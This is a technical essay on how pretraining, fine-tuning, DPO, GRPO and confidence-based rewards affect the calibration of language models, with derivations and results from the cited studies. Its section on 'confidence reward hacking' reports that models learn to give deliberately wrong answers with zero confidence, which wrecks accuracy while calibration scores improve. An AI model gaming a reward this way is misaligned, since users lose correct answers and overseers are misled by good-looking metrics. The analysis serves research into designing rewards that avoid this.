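Pretraining text includes many exam questions followed by their answers. Log loss is strictly proper for the next token, so if the answer given after similar questions is A in 80% of cases, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of q = 0.8. For q to be a calibrated probability of being right, the answers in the text must also be correct, and new questions must resemble the ones in the text.

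On questions with the options A to D, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed this in two calibration plots, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kadavath and colleagues had studied such questions in 2022 and had also asked models whether their own answers were true. They found that the probability of "true" was better calibrated when the prompt contained more examples, as Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) recount in *Know When You're Wrong*.

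Kalai and colleagues argue that a model should be calibrated at this stage. They consider multiplying the probability of every response above some threshold probability by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to s equals the model's total probability on those responses minus their share of the training text. If the model gives them 0.9 and their share is 0.8, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. A model that can make this adjustment should therefore end up with a total probability nearly equal to the share. The argument covers one threshold at a time, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

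### Calibration of meaning

Log loss scores tokens, so it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether pretrained models are nevertheless calibrated on the meaning of their answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

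Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the result of Błasiok and colleagues that an easy adjustment to a miscalibrated model's probabilities would reduce its loss. Suppose that on questions with 70% agreement, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would then reduce the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated about meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces the loss.

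A language model has to make the adjustment one token at a time, starting before the wording of its response is fixed. This is easy only if the model can already estimate, from the question alone, how often its responses will end in each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment when these estimates are available throughout the response. Like Błasiok and colleagues, they assume without proof that training finds such easy improvements.

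The theory predicts that pretrained models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or after a long chain of reasoning, when the model can't predict its final answer in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. Many models with further training were overconfident.

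Pretrained models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many individual chains of reasoning reached a different one. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated, as the theory requires, though this test used only one family of models and one dataset.

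Calibration doesn't prevent errors. If a calibrated model samples its answer to the exam question, it chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so it is right with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If it always chose A, it would be right with probability 0.8.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays occur once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of them wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their work, includes a proof that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum. A model could avoid the errors by replying "I don't know", but training with log loss favours that reply only as often as it appears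 in the training text.

### Fine-tuning on familiar material

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the proper loss but changes the data. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers to sort training questions into known and unknown ones, then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on equally large sets with different proportions of each. Sets with more known questions produced worse calibration. With known questions only, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged more than 85% even on wrong answers. With unknown questions only, accuracy and confidence rose together.

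Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the model fits known answers. Once it has fit them, training can lower the loss only by making the probabilities more extreme, as in the overfitted image networks of the previous section.

The selection of questions may also contribute. A set of only questions the model already answers correctly is a biased sample. For questions like the example, the model's first choice is right 80% of the time in general but 100% of the time in this set. The log loss on the set is therefore lowest at q = 1, which is accurate for the training questions but overconfident for new ones. By the same reasoning, training only on unknown questions should make a model underconfident. Wang and colleagues didn't find this, perhaps because they started from instruction-tuned models, which are often already overconfident.

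Removing 25% of the questions the model already knew improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead applied label smoothing or a similar penalty only to examples whose loss was already low. On multiple-choice tasks, this reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 65% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

### A reward for being right

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, so trainers often use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward contains no information about how confident the model should be in a particular answer. For the exam question, the expected reward is

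0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,

which rises in a straight line from 0.68 at q = 0.8 to 0.8 at q = 1. With more options it is Σ_k η_k q_k, the same linear objective as fine-tuning with −p, and the optimum again puts all the probability on the likeliest answer.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) present a version of this result for whole responses in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Their proposition, that every optimal model gives all its probability to a single correct response, is too strong as written. If several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the full reward. The reward removes probability from wrong responses but does not favor one correct response over another.

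Many training methods also include a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage. Write r_k for the reference model's probability of answer k. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ_k q_k η_k − β Σ_k q_k ln(q_k/r_k).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model. Because the q_k must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each q_k must be the same at the maximum, so η_k − β ln(q_k/r_k) − β takes the same value for every answer. Solving for q_k gives

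q_k = r_k e^(η_k/β) / Σ_j r_j e^(η_j/β).

For two live options, with r as the reference probability of A, this becomes

q/(1 − q) = [r/(1 − r)] × e^((2η − 1)/β).

Suppose β = 0.2 and the reference model is calibrated, so r = 0.8. The optimal odds are then the reference odds of 4 to 1 multiplied by e³ (about 20), or about 80 to 1, so q = 0.988. The table shows the optimal report for other cases with a calibrated reference model.

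| True η | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.668 | 0.900 |
| 0.6 | 0.647 | 0.803 | 0.988 |
| 0.8 | 0.879 | 0.988 | 0.999998 |
| 0.95 | 0.979 | 0.9994 | almost 1 |

A correction map exists only when the penalty is above zero, because different true probabilities then lead to different reports. Someone who knows β and the reference model's probabilities can recover η even if the reference model is miscalibrated. For two options, η = 1/2 + (β/2) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of r). In the example, the difference in log-odds is 3, so η = 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.

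### Preference training is a composite loss

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers in which a person or program has marked one as better. It applies log loss to the probability that the better answer wins. To compute this probability, it subtracts the reference model's log-odds for the two answers from the trained model's, multiplies the difference by β and applies a sigmoid. Suppose the pairs are the options A and B from questions like the example, with the right option marked as better. A then wins 80% of the time, so the loss is lowest when the sigmoid gives 0.8, which requires β times the difference to equal ln 4.

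With β = 0.2, the odds of A rise by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024. If the reference is calibrated at 4 to 1, training raises the odds to 4,096 to 1, so q = 0.9998. DPO is therefore a composite loss in the sense of the first section. The sigmoid gives a sound estimate of how often A beats B, but the probability of the letter A is far too high as a measure of confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

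### What the formula leaves out

The derivation treats an answer as a single choice and assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real models usually reason before they answer, and q then corresponds to how often repeated samples end in A. The probability a model gives the final letter can be quite different from q. For example, a model might reach A in 80 of 100 chains of reasoning and B in the other 20, yet give the final letter a probability of 0.99 every time because the reasoning has already stated the answer. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that generating the final letter merely extracts a decision from the reasoning, and that the letter's probability carries little information about confidence.

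Practical algorithms also differ from plain reward maximisation. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. With two options, this changes the speed of training but not its direction. For the same sampled answers, a question whose right answer is B produces exactly the opposite update from one whose right answer is A, so the average update still favours A. (GRPO also limits the size of each update, which this calculation ignores.)

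Yaldiz and colleagues left out the reference penalty and describe doing so as common practice. Without it, how close q gets to 1 depends on when training stops. Training also teaches the model to tell more questions apart, which changes η, but the formula holds η fixed.

### Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model became more accurate.

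Yaldiz and colleagues found a different pattern. They trained three already post-trained Qwen3 models on 500 questions each, using either log loss on the final letter or GRPO. The results below show accuracy and ECE, in percent, on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5 and 29.9 | 68.6 and 7.4 | 73.7 and 24.4 |
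| Qwen3-4B | 77.0 and 21.0 | 79.1 and 8.8 | 81.8 and 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 and 16.8 | 81.3 and 6.0 | 83.8 and 14.8 |

GRPO lowered the ECE of all three models, mainly by making them more accurate. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, mean confidence was already 97% to 98% before GRPO and rose by about one percentage point, while accuracy rose by three to six. ECE can therefore fall during reinforcement learning even while a model's mean confidence stays close to 100%.

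Supervised fine-tuning improved calibration here, although it had made Wang and colleagues' models overconfident. Its effect depends on both the training data and the model's starting point. Ordinary training questions include some that the model gets wrong, and when a model starts at 98% confidence with 77% accuracy, training on those questions strongly pushes its probabilities down. The comparison with GRPO is slightly uneven because the fine-tuned models chose a letter directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first.

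Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data in three ways and averaged the results over seven tasks. The last column shows the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

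The paper's abstract concludes that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The table supports this only for DPO, which worsened the ranking. GRPO left the ranking almost unchanged, and calibration error (ECE) fell with both methods. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how that first round affected it.

For open-ended tasks, Xie and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The starting model's confidence was close to 0 when its accuracy was low and jumped close to 1 when accuracy passed a certain level. The two-option formula predicts this pattern, because e^((2η − 1)/β) raises the reported probability when η is above one half and lowers it when η is below.

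Such a jump makes confidence hard to use. In one experiment, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a user could choose how cautious the system should be. By looking up documents for 58% of questions, the fine-tuned model got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from looking them up for every question.

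The fine-tuning data included the yes/no question about the model's own answers, labelled with whether each answer was right. Training on these labels applies a proper loss directly to correctness, which probably explains much of the improvement. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show that the improvement extends to new subjects.

### One temperature is not enough

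Dividing the logits by a fitted temperature corrected much of the overconfidence in image networks. The formula for a correctness reward suggests that this will work less well here. With β = 0.2 and a calibrated reference, the temperature needed to restore calibration is about 3.5 for questions with η = 0.55, 3.2 for η = 0.8, and 2.1 for η = 0.99. A temperature fitted on very hard questions would give an answer that is right 99% of the time a probability of only 0.94. Even an ideally trained model would therefore need different temperatures for easy and hard datasets.

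Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that this is a practical problem for models after preference training, because a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. They propose instead fine-tuning the model with log loss while adjusting a separate temperature and offset for each token to maximise the entropy, or spread, of its predictions on other questions.

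Maximising entropy makes an overconfident model less confident and needs no labelled answers. But entropy doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that maximising entropy alone could make the model underconfident, and they rely on the log loss to prevent this.

### Benchmarks also reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument from training rewards to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

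They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering with a probability η of being right is

η − (1 − η)t/(1 − t) = (η − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when η is above t. In the exam question, where η = 0.8, the model should answer A if t = 0.75 and abstain if t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

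With one threshold, the scoring is proper but not strictly proper, since it depends only on which side of t the model's probability is on. Using several thresholds gives more information about that probability. Suppose t varies evenly from 0 to 1, the test multiplies all points by 1 − t, and the model answers whenever t is below some value c. Its average score is then ηc − c²/2, which is highest at c = η. This is the Brier score in another form, so a test could reward calibrated probabilities without requiring the model to state them.

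Benchmarks affect model behaviour less directly than a training reward does, because their scores affect a model only if developers choose training methods and data to raise them. The 2025 preprint supports this step with an argument about incentives and the survey of benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that false answers are not inevitable because a model can abstain.

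One way to measure guessing is to divide a model's wrong answers by the total of its wrong answers and abstentions. This rate doesn't show how good the model's probabilities are. Consider a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.8 on 50 questions and 0.3 on another 50. If it answers everything, it makes 45 errors and never abstains, so its rate is 100%. If it answers only when its confidence is above 0.5, it makes 10 errors and abstains 50 times, so its rate is 17%. The probabilities are the same in both cases. A company can change the cut-off through example answers, a penalty for errors or an instruction in the prompt, so nobody can trace the rate to a single training objective.

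### Training for a spread of answers

Some recent methods change the objective so that a model keeps more than one answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several different answers in one response and reward it for each correct one. When the model can give two answers, the best response to the exam question lists both A and B, so the reward no longer pushes the model to drop B.

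The test used Qwen3-8B and compared lists of three answers with three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, the score for finding correct diagnoses rose from 0.62 with separate samples to 0.79 with lists. Asking the single-answer model for a list gave 0.67, so the training made a difference beyond the prompt. However, the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 0.50 to 0.42. On programming tasks, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

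Listing answers A and B doesn't show that A is four times as likely as B. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) train probabilities directly in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, though for a different purpose. They ask a model for a random number from a distribution named in the prompt. One training method matches the model's next-token probabilities to that distribution, and another applies ordinary log loss to numbers drawn from it. The requested distribution minimises both losses.

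In tests on 12 models, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four on types of distribution absent from the training data. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but some became worse at arithmetic. Reinforcement learning and preference training had therefore not permanently removed the ability to spread probability over several answers. However, the training data specify the right spread only for random choices and don't show how often A is the right answer to an exam question.

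Puri and colleagues' second method does address this. It has the model state a confidence c beside each answer and subtracts the average squared error of those confidences from the reward, so the training signal applies to c.

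## Can a reward for stated confidence still bias it?

A trainer can reward a language model for the confidence c it writes beside its answer. One natural reward is −|c − outcome|, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is absolute error with the sign reversed, so the average reward is highest at c = 1 when η is above one half and at c = 0 when η is below. If the model answers A to the exam question from the previous section, where η = 0.8, its average penalty is 0.32 if it states 0.8 and 0.2 if it states 1. Squared error removes this bias, as the first section showed.

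*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of the mistake. Ma and colleagues also reward a small absolute difference between c and a target, but their target is a smoothed measure of the model's accuracy instead of a single outcome. Expected absolute error is lowest when c equals the median of the target. If the target were the share of right answers among eight samples, the best report at η = 0.8 would be 7/8, or 0.875, which is still too high but much closer to 0.8 than 1 is.

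Other training methods have used proper scores. According to Tan and colleagues, SaySelf uses squared error, Rewarding Doubt uses a clipped form of log loss, and LoVeC applies log loss to a separate confidence for each sentence of a long answer. Another recent reward depends on how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence would leave their ranking unchanged, so a reward for ranking alone can't make the confidences accurate.

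### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt reward only the confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted to train reasoning and confidence at the same time. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of c. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The average reward is

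η[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − η)c² = η² − (c − η)².

For any given answer, the best confidence is c = η, which leaves an average reward of η². This rises with η, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the exam question, answering A with confidence 0.8 earns 0.64 on average. Answering A with confidence 1 earns 0.60, and answering B with an honest 0.2 earns only 0.04. (The average reward is also exactly twice the score from the test with evenly spread confidence thresholds in the previous section.)

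Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scores also work if the bonus for a right answer is large enough. Let R₁(c) and R₀(c) be the rewards for right and wrong answers given with confidence c. A model that is right with probability η and reports that confidence honestly earns ηR₁(η) + (1 − η)R₀(η) on average. As η rises, this average changes at a rate of R₁(η) − R₀(η), because small changes in c around the honest report have no first-order effect. An answer that is more likely to be right therefore never lowers the average reward, provided that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence.

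For RLCR, the difference R₁ − R₀ is 2c, which is never negative. With log loss and a bonus of 1, the difference is 1 + ln(c/(1 − c)), which falls without limit as c approaches 0. If the model may state arbitrarily low confidence, no finite bonus can keep this difference from becoming negative.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining information from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both relevant ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, ranging from school mathematics to graduate-level science. The classifier in the third row is a second language model that they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

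| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model trained for correctness alone had an accuracy of 0.63 and an ECE of 0.37, which add up to 1, so it must have stated a confidence of nearly 100% for every answer. Its accuracy and ECE also add up to 1 on the other datasets. Its stated confidence therefore carried almost no information. Right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones only half the time, as expected by chance.

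In a separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy stayed almost the same. The classifier did equally well there.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward, although its prompt also asked the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues added this discussion to the correctness-trained model, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the discussion from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and more than halved the length of its responses.

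An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question, at most one of which could be right, the RLCR model's confidences added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on other datasets. A proper reward makes honest confidence the best policy on the training questions, but it can't guarantee that the model's confidence will be accurate on a different kind of question.

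### When a wrong answer pays better

Suppose a trainer wants better calibration and doubles the squared-error term in RLCR. A right answer then earns 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one −2c². The best confidence is still c = η, but the average reward for an honest attempt becomes

η − 2η(1 − η) = η(2η − 1),

which is negative whenever η is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, so on hard questions the model does better by giving up.

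Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. They write Brier-1 for the RLCR reward, Brier-2 for the version with the doubled term, and Log-1 for a bonus of 1 combined with log loss. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt.

| True η | Brier-1 | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
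| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Under Log-1, giving up yields a higher reward whenever η is below about 0.65. All three rewards are strictly proper for the stated confidence, so a trainer who checked only for properness would miss this difference.

A model can learn this loophole gradually during training. If it occasionally writes "Unknown" with confidence 0 on a question where η is 0.4, those samples get a higher average reward under Brier-2 than its honest attempts, so training makes them more common.

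Without a bonus for right answers, a model can earn the highest possible reward on every question by giving a wrong answer with confidence 0. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B without this bonus, using either squared error or log loss, it got fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers right on all four of their datasets. Damani and colleagues describe SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt as effective but warn that such rewards can damage accuracy, particularly in larger models. Their experiments don't test that warning because their model had 7 billion parameters.

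For a proper reward, it is enough to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence the model can state. The same then holds at every higher confidence, because the reward for a right answer never falls as c rises and the reward for a wrong answer never rises. Tan and colleagues use this check to scale log loss. Their models stated confidence in whole percentages, which the researchers converted to values between 1/202 and 201/202. Multiplying log loss by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, makes the bonus large enough over that whole range. They also prove that every proper reward that passes this check is a weighted mixture of Kalai and colleagues' scoring rules with different confidence thresholds, apart from constant amounts for right and wrong answers.

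### Accuracy under rewards that models can exploit

Tan and colleagues compared 13 rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B, and also trained Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B on some of the same data. In their version of HotpotQA, easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither. The table below shows the results for Qwen 2.5 3B. The last column gives the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

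| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.420 | 0.551 | 0.53 |
| Brier-1 | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.417 | 0.064 | 0.75 |
| Brier-2 | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.286 | 0.041 | 0.89 |
| Log-1 | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.095 | 0.024 | 0.97 |
| Log loss × 0.19, plus bonus | 0.627 | 0.420 | 0.209 | 0.419 | 0.104 | 0.71 |

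Brier-2 removed about 16% of the right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Log-1, which has a higher threshold for giving up, reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level. Even on easy questions, the correctness-trained model was right only 63% of the time, so many of these questions probably fell below Log-1's threshold of 0.65. The scaled-down log loss left accuracy almost unchanged.

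Log-1, the model that gave up most often, also had the best calibration error and ranking in the table. If nearly every answer is wrong and has a confidence near 0, the confidences are accurate and the few right answers are easy to pick out. Anyone comparing the models only on ECE and ranking would choose Log-1, which got fewer than one question in ten right. Its average RLCR reward, which equals accuracy minus the mean squared error of the confidences, is only 0.054, compared with 0.213 for Brier-1.

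Some users might prefer a model that writes "Unknown" when it has less than a 50% chance of being right. A trainer who wants abstention should reward it separately. Brier-2 would set a threshold for abstaining only by accident, and it gives the same reward for "Unknown" as for an invented answer with confidence 0.

The thresholds don't predict how much a model will exploit a reward. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, Brier-2 only lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy on hard questions from 32.3% to 31.9%, although many of these questions must have been below Brier-2's threshold. On the more difficult DeepMath-103K, both Brier-2 and Log-1 reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, even on easy questions, where the model trained for correctness was right 53% of the time.

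The model's low initial accuracy may explain this collapse. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 answered only 16% of the DeepMath questions correctly, so giving up increased its reward on most of them, and a model that has given up produces no right answers to learn from. However, Qwen 3 4B started at 33%, also well below Log-1's threshold, and reached 79% with that reward. Tan and colleagues don't establish under what conditions a model will learn to give up.

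### The same best report with different penalties

Under any proper reward without this loophole, the best report is c = η, but the penalty for missing it depends on the reward. The average penalty for stating c instead of η is the integral of (t − η)w(t) from η to c, where w is the weight function. Overstating by a given amount is penalized more than understating by the same amount if w rises with confidence, and less if w falls.

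Tan and colleagues arrange rewards on a spectrum by this difference. RLCR is in the middle, with a constant w. The Overconfidence-k family is toward one end, with w proportional to 1/(1/k + c), which falls as c rises. The Underconfidence-k family is toward the other, with w proportional to 1/(1/k + 1 − c). The reward at the underconfident end is a hybrid of squared error and log loss that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

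A difference in penalties matters only if the model misses the best report, which can happen because stated confidence usually varies between samples. Suppose η is 0.6 and each report is 0.2 above or below some central value, with equal probability. The best central value is 0.6 under RLCR and 0.64 under Overconfidence-4. Under the hybrid it is 0.52, because high reports are penalized so heavily that a lower central value earns more reward on average.

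The table compares the penalties for two errors at η = 0.6 with the average overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points) that Tan and colleagues measured.

| Reward | Cost of stating 0.8 | Cost of stating 0.4 | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA-Modified | Qwen 3, HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 | 55 | 38 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 18 | 23 | 33 |
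| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 | −4 | 6 | 16 |
| Hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 | 1 | 5 | 18 |

Rewards near the top of the table generally left the models more overconfident, but there were exceptions. On HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 2.5 was less overconfident with Overconfidence-4 than with the hybrid. Qwen 3 was more overconfident with the hybrid than with RLCR, the opposite of what we would expect from the penalties.

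The biggest differences also have a simpler possible explanation. The Overconfidence-1000 reward may have been too weak to remove the models' initial overconfidence in 500 training steps. All these models were very overconfident before reinforcement learning. Qwen 2.5, for instance, started with a gap of 70 points on BigMath. Overconfidence-1000 penalises such a gap only weakly. Its penalty for stating 0.95 when η is 0.25 is about an eighth of RLCR's. Starting from a slightly underconfident model would help to separate the two explanations, because this reward also penalises small understatements weakly. (Its penalty for stating 0.6 when η is 0.8 is again about an eighth of RLCR's.) The model should still become overconfident if the difference in penalties is responsible, but stay underconfident if the weak penalty is responsible.

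Qwen 3 on DeepMath-103K didn't follow the order at all. It was 35 points overconfident with the mildest underconfident reward and only 10 points overconfident with Overconfidence-1000. Tan and colleagues attribute this to badly formatted responses, which lowered the measured accuracy by different amounts in different runs.

### Why models trained only for correctness still claim certainty

A correctness-only reward does not depend on the confidence the model states, so it does not bias that confidence in either direction. It is at the overconfident end of the spectrum only because Overconfidence-k approaches it as k grows. In the previous section, by contrast, the same reward directly raised q, the probability that the model gives its preferred answer.

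Nevertheless, stated confidence rose during this training. On HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 2.5's average confidence went from about 81% to 97%, while its accuracy went from 28% to 42%. The model wrote its answer first and its confidence afterwards. Once the answer is written, every confidence level earns the same reward, so the average policy update doesn't favour high numbers over low ones. The increase must have come indirectly. Training changed the reasoning and answers that precede the number, and it changed weights that the model uses both to produce them and to state its confidence. Random drift may also have contributed.

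A trainer therefore can't predict c from a correctness reward the way the earlier formulas predict q, because c depends on what the model already tended to write and on side effects that no loss function describes.

### How GRPO turned a proper reward into certainty

A proper reward can still produce badly biased confidence if the training algorithm changes the reward's effective weights. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied questions whose outcomes are partly random, such as the result of a laboratory experiment. The model states the probability that the answer is yes, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. This is log loss with the sign reversed, so the model does best by reporting its honest probability. The model has no separate answer to choose, which rules out confidence reward hacking.

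Their simplest experiment had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with a different true rate of yes. The "language model" was just a table of adjustable numbers that gave the chance of stating each of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category, so it could represent the right report for every category to within a rounding error. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a group of other genes in human cells, and tested it on genes absent from training. These are the calibration errors.

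| Algorithm | Synthetic data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the synthetic data, the model trained with ordinary GRPO ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, such reports are wrong by 0.24 on average, which is almost exactly the measured error. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it was 75% with all four methods, including RLOO and PPO, two other common reinforcement learning algorithms.

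The bias arises because GRPO divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Suppose 100 questions have a true rate of 0.8, so 80 outcomes are yes and 20 are no, and the model's sampled reports cluster around c = 0.8 with a small spread s. At c = 0.8, the reward for a yes, ln c, has a slope of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the reward for a no, ln(1 − c), has a slope of −1/0.2 = −5. Before this division, the total upward pull is 80 × 1.25 = 100 and the total downward pull is 20 × 5 = 100, so they balance, as they should for a proper reward at the true probability.

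GRPO compares several reports on the same question, so they all share the same outcome. The standard deviation of their rewards is about 1.25s if the outcome is yes and about 5s if it is no. After GRPO divides by this standard deviation, each yes pushes c up as strongly as each no pushes it down, with a strength of 1/s. With 80 yeses and 20 noes, the total upward push is four times the downward push, so c rises.

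The division thus acts as a class weight that depends on the model's current report, c. The weight b on a yes equals c, so at c = 0.8 each yes gets four times the weight of a no. By the class-weight map, the best report has odds equal to the true odds multiplied by c/(1 − c). With true odds of 4 to 1 and c = 0.8, these are 16 to 1, so the target is 0.94. Once c reaches 0.94, the target becomes 64 to 1, or 0.985. The target keeps rising until c reaches the highest value the model can state.

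When the reports are tightly clustered, the same cancellation occurs with any smooth, strictly proper reward. The reward's slope is (1 − c)w(c) for a yes and −c w(c) for a no. GRPO divides by a standard deviation proportional to the size of that slope, which leaves only its sign. The average pull is then (2η − 1)/s, exactly what GRPO would produce with the reward −|c − outcome|, the plausible mistake from the start of this section.

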